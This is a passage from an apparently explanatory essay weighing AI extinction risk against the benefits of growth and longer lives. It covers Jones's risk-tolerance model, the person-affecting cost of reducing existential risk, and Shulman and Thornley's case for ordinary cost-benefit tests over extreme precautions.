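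A delay also postpones economic growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asked what one-off risk of extinction people should accept for AI that raises growth to 10 per cent a year. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, they should accept a risk of up to 33 per cent. If extra income loses its value faster than that, the limit drops to 2 per cent or less, because people who already live comfortably gain more from staying alive than from buying more. But if AI also halves death rates, even these cautious people should accept about 25 per cent. *'The AI Dilemma'*, a reader's extension of the model, finds a weaker case for accepting high risks when society can pause to work on safety, or can grow without advanced AI.

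### Where future generations still matter

Advocates may still need to count future generations to rank AI above every other cause. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* counts only people alive today. It assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century and that spending $1 billion a year would remove a hundredth of that risk. On those assumptions, each year of life saved costs about $9,200 on average, which is cheaper than much healthcare spending in rich countries but far more expensive than the best global health programmes. A commenter put the risk from AI at 10 per cent within 50 years and assumed that spending $1 billion once would remove a hundredth of it. That gave a cost of $125 per life saved, far below the roughly $5,000 it costs GiveWell's top charities to save a life. Someone who accepts the paper's more cautious assumptions therefore has to count future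 generations to put AI first, while someone who shares the commenter's does not.

Very large sacrifices are harder to justify without counting future generations. Shulman and Thornley say that a government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad might pay scientists to leave risky fields, build sealed underground colonies, and cut pensions and medical care to fund further precautions, all for minuscule reductions in risk. They expect voters to reject such a policy, and they think longtermists should campaign for the ordinary cost-benefit test instead.

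They argue that this would achieve nearly as much, because the most effective precautions already pass the test and each one leaves less risk for the next to remove. Suppose safer laboratories and an early-warning system would each halve a 1 per cent risk from engineered pathogens. The first adopted would remove half a percentage point, and the second only a quarter of a point. Longtermists could then persuade citizens to pay for things that do little for people now alive, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion a year.

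That argument is less convincing if the only reliable way to make AI safe is to wait many decades. If AI could have saved most of the people who would die in the meantime, the delay would probably not be justified by the interests of people alive today, and its supporters would have to appeal to those of future generations.
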